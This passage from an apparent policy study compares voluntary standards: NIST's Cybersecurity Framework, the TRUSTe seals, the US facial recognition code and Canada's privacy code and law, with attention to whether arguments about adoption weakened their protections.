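Some critics thought that Appendix B would make infrastructure less safe. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework*, a commentary on the October draft, called the appendix a "privacy tax" on cybersecurity. If a bank discovered new malicious software and wanted to warn other banks, the appendix said it should pass on only the personal data "necessary to describe or mitigate the incident". Its lawyers would have to decide what was necessary, and the warning might arrive late or not at all. The commentary also said that deleting the word "should" in October had arguably made the text harsher, because it turned recommendations into commands.

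Cate, a law professor who wrote as an adviser to a policy centre at the law firm Hunton & Williams, objected that notice and consent are a poor basis for security work. He added that the requirements "may not be voluntary for long". In *Why Privacy Pros Should Embrace NIST's Final Cybersecurity Framework*, Santalesa, who had joined many of NIST's working-group calls, also welcomed the more flexible replacement.

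On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, praised the October draft's extensive controls on collecting and storing personal data. EPIC (2013) had earlier supported basing privacy protection on the Fair Information Practice Principles. It was more worried about the National Security Agency's (NSA) influence on NIST, after reports that the NSA may have put a backdoor into an encryption method that NIST had approved.

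If the critics were right, removing the appendix reduced the risk of a successful attack on infrastructure but increased one third-party harm, the loss of privacy. The argument is plausible for urgent warnings, which often have to go out within hours. It is much less convincing for other parts of the appendix, such as deleting old personal data, which leaves less for an intruder to steal. Nobody produced measurements on either point.

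### What counted as adoption

NIST also had trouble defining the adoption it wanted to increase. After the November workshop, it proposed that an organisation counts as an adopter if it uses the framework as a key part of "identifying, assessing, prioritizing, and/or communicating" its cyber risks, its current efforts against them and the steps it still needs to take. Because of the "and/or", a company could count as an adopter by using the framework to present its risks to the board, even if it had not reduced any of them.

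Workshop participants seemed broadly to agree with this. Many later written comments also supported putting the definition in the framework, but others proposed different definitions or wanted the details kept out. Version 1.0 has no formal definition, though it recommends using the framework as a "key part" of a company's process for managing risk.

So the text had lost its privacy appendix partly to encourage adoption, and there was still no agreed way to measure it. In terms of the earlier formula, *n* × *r*, NIST could not count *n*, and its proposed definition of adoption would have included companies for which *r* was zero.

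### Infrastructure whose failure would be catastrophic

The order did single out severe risk, giving Homeland Security 150 days to list infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects". The department would notify the owners in confidence, and they could ask it to reconsider. But it could not list commercial information technology products or consumer services, so a widely used operating system was excluded even if thousands of plants depended on it.

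Owners on the list had no new duties. They had priority for security clearances, agencies tracked whether they joined the voluntary programme, and regulators had to consider the list when reviewing their own rules. NIST wrote no stricter set of outcomes for them, so version 1.0 has the same core for a dam that could flood a city as for one that could flood a field.

The owner also decides how much risk to tolerate. Under the core, infrastructure owners should consider their role in critical infrastructure when they decide, which brings in some concern for outsiders. But like the adopters in the earlier disaster example, an owner who decides mainly on business needs could still leave out most of the harm to outsiders.

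The wording on severe risk changed between drafts, in both directions:

- The October introduction encouraged companies to factor in "larger systemic risks inherent to critical infrastructure". That clause was not in the August introduction, and version 1.0 dropped it.
- Version 1.0 added that companies should consider the effects of an incident on people's health and safety and on the environment. Participants at the November workshop had asked for more emphasis on these.
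- In August, companies were to choose tiers that would "reduce cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure". In version 1.0, they were to reduce the risk to their critical assets "to levels acceptable to the organization", and NIST encouraged higher tiers only where these would be cost-effective.

The last change probably matters most, because it moves attention from the infrastructure the public depends on to what the company finds acceptable. NIST recorded that many commenters wanted the tiers clarified, but did not explain this wording. The president's instructions had included cost-effectiveness from the start, so the change may have come as much from those instructions as from the wish for wider adoption.

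NIST put off other topics that bear on severe risk. The August draft listed areas where standards were not ready, including supply chains and conformity assessment (checking whether an organisation meets a standard). In that draft, NIST warned that disruption in one sector could have a "cascading and adverse impact" on another. In October, it dropped interdependencies from the list's heading on supply chains. In February 2014, it moved the whole list out of the framework into a companion roadmap, NIST (2014).

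The recorded reason for leaving these topics unfinished was that they needed more research and more mature standards. This is believable for supply chains, where NIST described fragmented practices and little agreement. For conformity assessment, the drafts also stressed the burden of checks on companies, including delays in bringing products to market. Concern about that burden may partly explain why the framework had no independent test of compliance.

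### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

Congress wrote NIST's role into law in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 but kept the framework voluntary. For the first revision, NIST drew on a workshop with about 800 people and 105 responses to a request for information. NIST still gave considerable weight to adoption. Its *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018), version 1.1, promised existing users "minimal or no disruption".

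Even so, version 1.1 added a supply chain category with five outcomes, and an outcome on handling reports of security flaws. By then NIST had studied how companies manage their suppliers, and its *Key Practices* describes 18 case studies from 2014 and 2015. These additions support the argument that a sponsor can start with a light text and add to it once organisations are using it.

Efforts to check compliance made less progress. The first draft of version 1.1, from January 2017, had a section called "Measuring and Demonstrating Cybersecurity", but in the final text that section was about self-assessment. NIST has never certified organisations against the framework.

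Version 2.0, released in February 2024, added a sixth function, govern, which covers matters such as who is responsible for cyber risk and how senior managers oversee it. These are largely deployment-readiness requirements. The supply chain category moved into this function and grew from five outcomes to ten.

NIST also rewrote the framework for organisations of every kind, on the grounds that many outside critical infrastructure already used it. It replaced the core's outcomes on an organisation's place in critical infrastructure, and on how that role should affect its risk tolerance, with more general ones. One of these covers understanding the services that outsiders depend on. A power company can still consider a blackout under that outcome, but the text is less direct about the public's stake in how much risk the company tolerates.

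### Uptake and effects

Early reports showed encouraging awareness of the framework but contained little about security. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NIST Releases Update on Implementation of Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) reports that by December 2014 people in the critical sectors generally knew of the framework, though awareness was weaker among smaller firms. NIST also found that the tiers "appear to be the least-used part of the Framework", according to Hogan Lovells' *NIST Issues Update on Cybersecurity Framework, Highlights Priorities Moving Forward*. The research firm Gartner later estimated that about 30% of US organisations used the framework in 2015. In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it.

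The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked for better evidence in several reviews. In 2020 it reported that 12 organisations using the framework had seen varying degrees of improvement, such as identifying risks better. But the agencies responsible for each sector had not collected data on sector-wide improvements. In 2022 GAO found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only 3 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. They had taken first steps towards determining it in 4 more and none in the other 9.

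Eight years after version 1.0, the government did not know how many infrastructure operators followed the framework. The 12 organisations provide some evidence that it can help, but they assessed themselves and were not compared with similar organisations that didn't use it. Catastrophic attacks are also so rare that data of this kind could hardly show an effect on them. There is no way to tell whether removing Appendix B attracted more users, because NIST never released a version that kept it.

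### Binding rules after Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days, and many filling stations ran dry. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. NIST's August 2013 draft had recommended a second proof of identity against this sort of attack, but it put the recommendation in the section on areas for improvement rather than making it an outcome in the core.

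Within weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, ordered major operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. A second order in July required specific protective measures. Operators complained that it was too rigid, and in 2022 the agency let them choose how to achieve the required results. This was similar to the flexibility of NIST's framework, but operators had to submit a plan for approval and could not opt out.

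Congress passed a wider reporting law in 2022. Once the detailed rule takes effect, critical infrastructure companies will have to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the White House acknowledged that voluntary approaches had brought real improvements, but it blamed the lack of mandatory requirements for "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes".

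The move to binding rules has been uneven. The Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to check the cybersecurity of water systems, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court. At the start of 2026, the pipeline orders had been renewed repeatedly and were still in force. The Transportation Security Administration had proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railways in November 2024, based partly on NIST's framework, but it was not yet final. The government had postponed the final incident-reporting rule until May 2026. Version 2.0 of the framework remained voluntary for most private companies.

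On privacy harm to third parties, the case supports the idea that adoption arguments change a standard's content. NIST weakened the protections against that harm and gave the risk to uptake as one of its reasons. The case is inconclusive on severe risk. Coverage of supply chains grew while other wording became weaker, and before NIST wrote its first draft, the order had left infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic without any special requirements.

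## Privacy seals and the facial recognition code in the United States

The idea that protecting privacy attracts customers predates the appendix NIST deleted from its Cybersecurity Framework. In the late 1990s, online shoppers had no easy way to tell which websites would protect their personal details, so several organisations began selling websites *privacy seals*, badges showing that an outside body had certified the site. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which had the support of IBM, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. TRUSTe's motto, according to Caslon Analytics' *Online Consumers guide*, was "Building A Web You Can Believe In".

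The Obama administration made a similar argument about trust in 2012, when it planned a series of privacy codes that companies and consumer groups would write together. One of them covered facial recognition. Neither that code nor the TRUSTe seal did much for privacy. The code had almost no rules, and TRUSTe had modest ones but barely checked whether companies followed them.

### What TRUSTe required, and who paid

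Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, reports that TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy contained. By the time of his study, a site also had to assess its own practices, disclose what information it collected and how it used it, and take part in TRUSTe's complaint process. But some of the rules repeated duties that sites already had. For example, federal law required a way to unsubscribe from emails, and the credit card networks required sites to encrypt card numbers. TRUSTe did not limit how many emails a site could send or restrict the software a site offered.

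The sites TRUSTe certified funded the program, each paying up to $7,999 a year. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it approved a site. In Lerner and Tirole's terms, it was a friendly certifier. It marketed the seal to websites as a way to increase adoption, quoting a property site that credited the seal with "an increase in registrations".

In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, citing TRUSTe and its rival BBBOnLine as examples.

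### Edelman's study of certified sites

Edelman suspected *adverse selection*, which occurs when the people most eager for a deal are the ones the other side least wants. For instance, people who expect to fall ill are keener to buy health insurance. Similarly, a dishonest website has a lot to gain from a badge of honesty, and will buy one if the certifier doesn't check carefully.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

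To test this, Edelman needed to know how sites really behaved. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Edelman combined these results with the seal programmes' membership lists for about half a million of the most popular sites:

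| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

So a shopper who saw the TRUSTe seal had reason to trust the site slightly less. The difference between sites with and without the seal remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for traffic and site type. It also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

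The share of TRUSTe's members that were untrustworthy seems to have risen, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table covers only members among the most popular sites.) Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did at the time of the study.

Edelman suggests that some shoppers learn slowly, or never learn, that a seal is worthless. The reputable companies that joined first gave the seal a good name, and worse sites could then profit from it for years. The economic model, by contrast, assumes that users recognize lax certifiers, in which case a worthless seal would disappear.

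An important limit of the study is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam, spyware and scams, whereas the seal mostly concerned privacy policies. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that shoppers take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. That seems right, but the study is still better evidence of whether certified sites were safe than of whether they kept their privacy promises. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

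TRUSTe objected to an early version of the study, writing that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation programme "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". It added that two of the four offenders Edelman had named were no longer members, and that a third was on its list by mistake. Removing those three from the figures only lowers the rate to 5.1%.

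The evidence that BBBOnLine did better is weaker. With only three bad sites among its members, the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or forms, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though also not significant.

BBBOnLine was stricter than TRUSTe. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record and meet about three dozen privacy rules. It charged about as much as TRUSTe but had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. This fits the argument that strict standards attract fewer followers. But TRUSTe's wider uptake did little for shoppers if its seal didn't change how members behaved.

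### The Federal Trade Commission's case

TRUSTe rarely punished the companies it certified. Edelman found that it had revoked two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated the company Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

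In November 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it recertified every member each year, but according to the complaint it had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let websites describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status.

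The order did not make the seal's rules stricter. The FTC could hold TRUSTe to its promise of annual reviews, but that promise was fairly easy to keep because the rules were weak.

### The White House's trust argument

The White House's *Consumer Data Privacy in a Networked World* (2012) argued for privacy protection largely as a way to maintain consumer trust. Americans were spending $145 billion a year in online shops, and the report said consumers "must continue to trust networked technologies" if such benefits were to be preserved. It proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which included a right to control what personal data companies collect and how they use it. Companies were to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

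The administration wanted Congress to put these rights into law. In the meantime, companies and consumer groups would meet to write codes of conduct for particular technologies. No company would have to adopt a code, but the FTC could enforce it against any company that publicly did so.

This argument about adoption favours strict rules, since people would presumably trust a service more if it asked their permission. But it works best for harms that people notice. A shopper who learns that a website sold her address may stop using the site, but if a camera identifies her in the street without her knowledge, she has no reason to lose trust in anyone. The White House report recognised a similar problem with data brokers, which collect information about people who may not know the brokers exist. It said that where individual control was impractical, brokers should compensate with other protections,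 such as explaining publicly what they do.

### The dispute over identifying strangers

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, convened talks on facial recognition in February 2014. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the aim was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" that applied the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights to commercial uses. The talks ended in June 2016 with NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*.

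A facial recognition system turns a picture of a face into a set of measurements, called a template, and compares it with stored templates. It can confirm that the person unlocking a phone is its owner. It can also search a database to identify an unknown person, and this use caused the dispute. Consumer groups wanted a general rule that companies must get people's permission before identifying them. If a company stored templates only of people who had agreed, its system would find no match for anyone else it scanned.

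Identification without consent was the most serious harm at issue. It clearly harms third parties, in this case passers-by, though it isn't a severe risk. It is also hard to undo because, as the consumer groups pointed out, people can change a password but not the dimensions of their face.

The FTC had recommended a similar rule in 2012. It considered a hypothetical app that could identify strangers and recommended limiting it to people who had chosen to take part, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Google and Microsoft already left facial recognition features off unless users turned them on, according to DW's *Tech industry wants your face, but not your permission* (2015), while Facebook's users had to opt out.

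Even so, the two sides could not agree on consent. CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* reports that on 11 June 2015 the privacy groups left a meeting early after it made no progress on the issue. They had spent about 40 hours in 11 meetings. On 16 June nine advocates, including representatives of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Consumer Watchdog, announced their withdrawal. Their statement, published by the EFF (2015), complained that industry could not agree on "any concrete scenario" in which companies should need permission. The advocates could not get agreement even on the case of an unknown company tracking a person walking down a public street and identifying them by name.

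NTIA said it was disappointed, but continued the talks with those who remained. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, still expected agreement on notice, data security and control over sharing, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*.

### How the drafts changed

The ACLU and trade groups wanted different wording in the early proposals, which NTIA (2014) collected in July 2014. The ACLU wrote that people "must" have the right to see, correct and delete their face data, and that they could withdraw consent at any time. It also wrote that a company "must" describe its policies, while the International Biometrics & Identification Association (IBIA), a trade group, suggested "should". The ACLU required companies to keep data secure, but other trade groups suggested "commercially reasonable measures".

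In August 2014 IBIA published its own recommendations, with a section on opting in or out (IBIA, 2014). IBIA counted walking into an office building as opting in, because "anything else is impractical". This is very weak consent, since somebody who works in the building can hardly refuse. After the walkout, IBIA dropped the section from its July 2015 draft.

NetChoice also presented a draft that month, NTIA's *Guidelines for the Collection and Use of Facial Recognition*. Neither industry draft required consent before identification, but both contained protections that later disappeared:

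| Protection | Industry drafts, July 2015 | NTIA draft, March 2016 | Final text, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before identifying somebody | None | None | None |
| Control over sharing face data | NetChoice: companies "should" give it | Companies "are encouraged" to give it, for sharing with outside companies | The same, but sister companies don't count as outsiders |
| Limits on collection or use | IBIA: use data only for the stated purpose | Collect and keep only what the business reasonably needs | None |
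| Correcting face data | IBIA: provide a way to do it | Encouraged to provide a way | Describe the process, if there is one |
| Challenging a refusal of entry | NetChoice: companies "should" allow it | None | None |
| Independent audits | IBIA: carry them out periodically | None | None |

The final text encourages companies to post a notice where they use facial recognition on their own premises. It also encourages them to consider some questions before they start, such as whether people will be in the database voluntarily. A company that considered that question could then add people without asking and still have followed the text. The firmest wording is on data security, where companies "should" have reasonable safeguards.

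The code does not apply to security uses, including detecting shoplifters, or to counting visitors and estimating their age or sex. In its draft, NetChoice had specified what a company must do to comply, which would have given the FTC requirements to enforce. The final text describes itself as "general guidelines" and lets companies decide how to apply them.

### Industry's reasons

Some of the reasons for the later cuts appear in comments on a marked-up draft that NTIA circulated in March 2016. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, asked to delete the section on limiting data collection because "we prefer not to place restrictions on data itself, but on uses". An unnamed commenter marked that section and the sections on purposes and access as already covered by the transparency principle. The draft of 1 May 2016 contained none of the three sections.

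The second reason is unconvincing. A company can tell people how long it keeps their face data without keeping any less of it, so deleting the limit was a substantive change. But industry did not always push for weaker wording. The Consumer Technology Association thought that letting people "control" the sharing of their data was vague and suggested "consent to" instead, which would have been stricter. The group did not adopt that change, but it did adopt the firmer wording on security, which the association had also proposed.

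Industry gave other reasons for its position on identification:

- **Mandate.** "Privacy and anonymity are not the same", IBIA (2014) argued. In its view, the talks were about privacy, so a right to go unrecognised was outside NTIA's authority.
- **Variety.** The final text, like IBIA's draft of July 2015, states that facial recognition has too many different uses for detailed practices to be feasible.
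- **Practicality.** Consent is awkward at the door of an office building, and a shoplifter would obviously refuse it.

The argument about mandate is hard to reconcile with the White House report, which set out a right for people to control what companies collect about them. The other two are good arguments for exceptions, but the consumer groups were asking for a general rule that allowed exceptions, and the code already excluded security uses. Neither justifies letting an advertiser identify somebody in the street without permission.

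Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law, one of the nine who withdrew, had another explanation. Most of industry's representatives worked for trade associations, which have no products that angry customers could abandon. The associations could therefore take a harder line than their members, according to The Register's *In your face, US citizens! Govt can’t save you from corporate eyes* (2015). This complicates the earlier argument that a shared reputation gives an industry a reason to regulate itself, because here the companies with famous brands were more careful than the associations that spoke for them. Bedoya was hardly neutral, though, and by his account Facebook and Microsoft also rejected the proposal. Microsoft told DW that it would support an industry-wide opt-in rule only if there was a consensus.

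Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America thought the process could never have worked. She wrote in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA* (2015) that companies had "no incentive" to agree to anything that might constrain their business. Szabo disagreed, telling CIO that all the standards under discussion limited business in some way. That was true of some of the proposals in his own draft, but much less true of the final text.

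### Weak text and weak enforcement

TRUSTe's seal had both weak enforcement and permissive rules, though the FTC's case concerned only enforcement. With perfect enforcement, Gratis Internet would have lost its certification for breaking its own privacy policy, and no member would have missed an annual review. But enforcement could not have stopped a site that sent its users hundreds of emails a week, because the rules allowed it.

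The 2012 plan relied on the FTC to enforce the codes, but the facial recognition code left it almost nothing to enforce. A company could announce that it followed the code's recommendations, identify every passer-by and keep the data indefinitely. Because most of its provisions only encourage companies to act, the FTC would have struggled to show that the company had broken a promise.

The two problems need different remedies. Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for careless approvals and publishing complaints about certified sites, which could have improved TRUSTe's checks but would not have helped with the facial recognition code. U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) reports a joint statement in which several consumer groups said the one good thing about the code's final text was that it helped make the case for legislation.

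### Binding law on face data

Illinois and Texas already had such laws. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, required companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data, and the Texas law was similar. Together the two laws covered about one in eight Americans in 2015 (The Intercept, 2015). Bedoya feared that a weak federal code would undermine them.

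Instead, the state laws became much more important than the code. In 2015 an Illinois man sued Facebook over a feature that suggested names for the faces in users' photos. Facebook settled the Illinois litigation for $650 million, and in 2024 its parent company, Meta, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. The Illinois law was also used against Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photos from the web and sold a service that could identify strangers by matching their faces against those photos. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the ACLU and agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies nationwide.

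The FTC has brought a case over one of the security uses the code excluded. It alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters and wrongly flagged innocent customers. In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

On third-party harm, the evidence from this case is inconclusive but leans against the idea that adoption arguments weaken a standard. The main adoption argument, which was about trust, favoured consent. Industry may well have resisted a consent rule because it wanted to use facial recognition more widely, but its recorded reasons were about mandate and practicality. The consumer groups' absence could also explain the cuts made after June 2015, but not the missing consent rule, which industry had refused while those groups were still taking part.

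## Canada's privacy code, from voluntary standard to law

In 1996 the Canadian Standards Association (CSA), a private non-profit body, published the *Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information*, a single privacy standard agreed on by Canadian businesses and consumer groups. Four years later Parliament copied the code into a law whose long title begins "An Act to support and promote electronic commerce". Most of the code's protections stayed the same or became stricter in the law, which is the opposite of what we would expect if adoption arguments weaken protections.

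### How the committee wrote the code

The CSA started work on the code in 1991 and had a first draft by the end of 1994. Its committee unanimously approved the final text in December 1995. Jim Savary, the economist who chaired the CSA committee, described the process to Parliament's Standing Committee on Industry in February 1999 (*INDY Committee Meeting*, 1999).

The committee had 44 members. Consumer organisations, industry and government each held a third of the votes, and other members could debate but not vote. Under the CSA's rules, the largest group could never outvote the two smallest combined. A smaller drafting group had at most two or three government officials, and its other members came from companies and advocacy groups.

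The drafters began with the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and with Quebec's privacy law for private companies. They also commissioned a study of privacy laws around the world.

The code's introduction argues mildly for adoption, saying that organisations following the code "can materially demonstrate their commitment" to protecting personal information. It also gives a second purpose, to let other countries measure how well Canada protected such information.

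### The ten principles

An organisation that adopts the code has to follow all ten principles:

1. **Accountability.** Name somebody who is responsible for compliance.
2. **Identifying purposes.** Decide why the information is needed before or when collecting it.
3. **Consent.** Get people's informed consent to collect, use or disclose their information, "except where inappropriate".
4. **Limiting collection.** Collect only what those purposes require, by fair and lawful means.
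5. **Limiting use, disclosure and retention.** Don't use or disclose the information for anything else without consent, unless the law requires it, and keep it only as long as necessary.
6. **Accuracy.** Keep it as accurate and up to date as the purposes require.
7. **Safeguards.** Protect it according to how sensitive it is.
8. **Openness.** Make privacy policies easy to obtain.
9. **Individual access.** Let people see their information and correct it.
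10. **Challenging compliance.** Give people somebody to complain to.

Some of the code's requirements concern readiness for deployment, such as naming a responsible person. Others can stop a company from doing something profitable. The code also protects people who aren't customers, because its consent principle applies to anyone whose information an organisation collects, from any source.

The committee made its starting point stricter. The OECD guidelines, which the code reprints in an appendix, call for knowledge or consent "where appropriate", whereas the code makes consent the rule. The code also limits how long organisations may keep data, and it forbids them to refuse somebody a service for withholding information that the service doesn't need. The OECD's principles contain neither rule. (The code also says "shall" where the OECD says "should", but that means less, because the OECD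 was largely advising governments.)

Businesses got some leniency in return. A company could offer customers a box to tick if they didn't want their names and addresses passed on, and treat everyone who left it blank as having agreed. A note to the consent principle suggested that a direct marketing firm buying a mailing list might not have to ask the people on it for consent, although the seller was expected to have obtained it.

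The committee had what Savary called a "surprisingly lengthy and intense discussion" about whether to offer a logo to companies that complied. As far as he knew, nothing came of it. Companies could still hire an independent auditor and advertise the result.

### What Parliament copied and what it changed

The government introduced its privacy bill in 1998. That bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, but the government brought it back, and in April 2000 it became the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000). Section 5 orders organisations to comply with Schedule 1, which the Act heads as the principles of the CSA's code. The schedule reproduces the principles and their commentary almost word for word, and the main changes are in the body of the Act:

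| Subject | Model Code, 1996 | Act, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Voluntary | Compulsory for most commercial activity |
| Exceptions to consent | Open-ended, with examples | Only those listed in the Act |
| Refusing people access to their data | Open-ended, with examples such as prohibitive cost | Only on grounds listed in the Act |
| Test of the purpose itself | No general test | A reasonable person must consider it appropriate |
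| "Should" | A recommendation | A recommendation |
| Outside complaints | Left to whatever bodies already exist | To the federal Privacy Commissioner, then the Federal Court |

The Act added the test of purpose, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada calls the Act's "over-arching rule". Suppose a gym puts cameras in its changing rooms and has every member sign a consent form. The gym could argue that it had followed the code's consent principle, but it would still break the Act.

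Parliament narrowed the code's scope. The code was meant for any organisation, including charities and clubs, while the Act mainly covers commercial activity and exempts journalism. Savary said legislators had added the journalistic exemption themselves. There is no sign that they did so to encourage online shopping.

### What became of the "should" clauses

The code's drafters used "should" for recommendations, and Parliament kept that meaning. Under section 5, the word "does not impose an obligation". *Legislative “should”s* (2018), a post on a University of British Columbia law site, describes this as a notable case of advice in a statute.

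One of these clauses recommends that a company tell people why it wants their information before or when it collects it. Another recommends that the staff collecting the information be able to explain the purpose. Savary defended both on practical grounds. Someone taking telephone orders may not be able to answer every question immediately, but the company still has to make a reasonable effort to explain its purposes, and it needs consent before it uses the data. The advice to destroy data that is no longer needed also matters little, because the fifth principle already forbids keeping it.

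The wording weakens protection more for sensitive information, such as medical records. Companies "should generally" get express consent, meaning the person actually says yes, but the binding clause only requires them to consider sensitivity when choosing how to ask. A company could therefore argue that it had considered the sensitivity and that silence was enough.

Under ANSI's test, either making these clauses mandatory or deleting them would have been a substantive change. Parliament did neither, which was better for privacy than what happened in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, where a recommendation on monitoring was weakened to a permission.

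### Why the protections held

Pressure from Europe is probably the best explanation for the law. The European Union's data protection directive, adopted in 1995 and in force from October 1998, restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. If Canada had weakened the code, its companies could have lost access to European data. In December 2001 the European Commission accepted that the Act gave adequate protection. But European pressure didn't make a law inevitable, since the United States reached a deal with the Commission in 2000 that let American companies certify themselves. The pressure is also harder to connect to particular clauses, because the CSA's representatives did not attribute any of the code's requirements to the directive in their 1999 testimony.

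The consumer seats probably mattered more for the code itself. In the American talks on facial recognition, industry could carry on after the privacy groups left, but in Canada consumer organisations held a third of the votes and the committee's rules required much more than a simple majority. The same rules gave business considerable influence, which may be why the principles are firm but the commentary is often loose. When Antoine Dubé, an MP from Quebec, complained that phrases like "reasonable effort" were vague, Savary agreed that a text written by consensus was perhaps less specific than legislation.

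The evidence that businesses accepted the code because they expected a law is weaker. Savary told MPs that some companies had put off adopting the code until they saw what the legislation looked like, but this affected uptake after 1996, not the text. He also said that the members had worked on it as a voluntary code, and he declined to guess whether they would have written it differently for Parliament. In principle, the prospect of a law could lead companies either to accept a reasonable code in the hope of avoiding something worse, or to resist any wording that might later bind them, as some may have done with NIST's framework.

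The adoption argument also differed. NIST worried about uptake of the standard, whereas the Canadian government wanted people to adopt the technology and argued that they would shop online if the law protected their information. Once compliance was compulsory, a lighter text would not have brought in more followers. The law had largely fixed *n* in *n* × *r*, so the government had less reason to give up any *r*.

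The timing limits how much this case can prove. The committee finished the code before the government introduced its bill to promote electronic commerce. Gérald Lavallée, the committee's vice-chair, said the code was meant for the private sector in general, however companies did business. The argument that privacy protection would encourage electronic commerce therefore can't explain why the code was strict. It could have led Parliament to weaken the code, but there is little sign that it did.

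### Critics of the law

Wording that a committee could accept was harder to apply as law. Lawson commented on the code for the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, during a review in 2002 and 2003. In *CSA Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information, CAN/CSA-Q830-96*, she wrote that important parts were so vague that they were "subject to widely differing interpretation". The CSA published a second edition in 2003 with amendments that followed from the Act, but Schedule 1 still reproduces the 1996 text.

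Enforcement has been a bigger weakness. In February 2021 the federal Privacy Commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview AI, the face-matching company, had broken Canadian privacy law by collecting Canadians' images without consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The Canadian rules clearly covered this third-party harm, which the American facial recognition code had failed to address. Yet the federal commissioner could neither fine Clearview nor order it to delete the images. OpenMedia, a campaign group, complains that companies violating privacy rights in Canada routinely face "no meaningful financial consequences".

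The code also had a gap in its coverage of rare, large harms. It required safeguards against theft and loss, but it didn't require a company to tell anyone when they failed, even if a thief had taken millions of records. In 2015 Parliament enacted a duty to report serious breaches, and it took effect in 2018. Nothing in the 1999 testimony suggests the committee left such a duty out to encourage uptake. Few laws anywhere required breach reports in the mid-1990s, so the drafters may not have thought of it.

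### Bill C-36

The government has been trying to replace the Act's privacy rules since 2020. Bills from 2020 and 2022 died before Parliament could pass them, according to *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026). The 2022 bill also contained a separate law on AI, which the government left out of Bill C-36, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*.

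The government introduced the third attempt, *Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), in June 2026. The proposed law's long title again contains an adoption argument, this time "to support and promote digital commerce". In its backgrounder on the bill (Government of Canada, 2026), the government also calls the law a key element in advancing its national AI strategy.

The bill would still be stricter than the current Act in several ways. It recognises a "fundamental right of privacy" and gives people a right to have their data deleted. Companies would face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, for most violations, and up to C$25 million or 5% for certain offences, according to Gowling WLG, a law firm. The bill would move the duties from a schedule taken from the CSA's code into the main text of the law, but many of the headings still follow the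 CSA's principles, from accountability to challenging compliance. It also provides for codes of practice and certification programmes, so industry could again write privacy standards, but a regulator would have to approve them.

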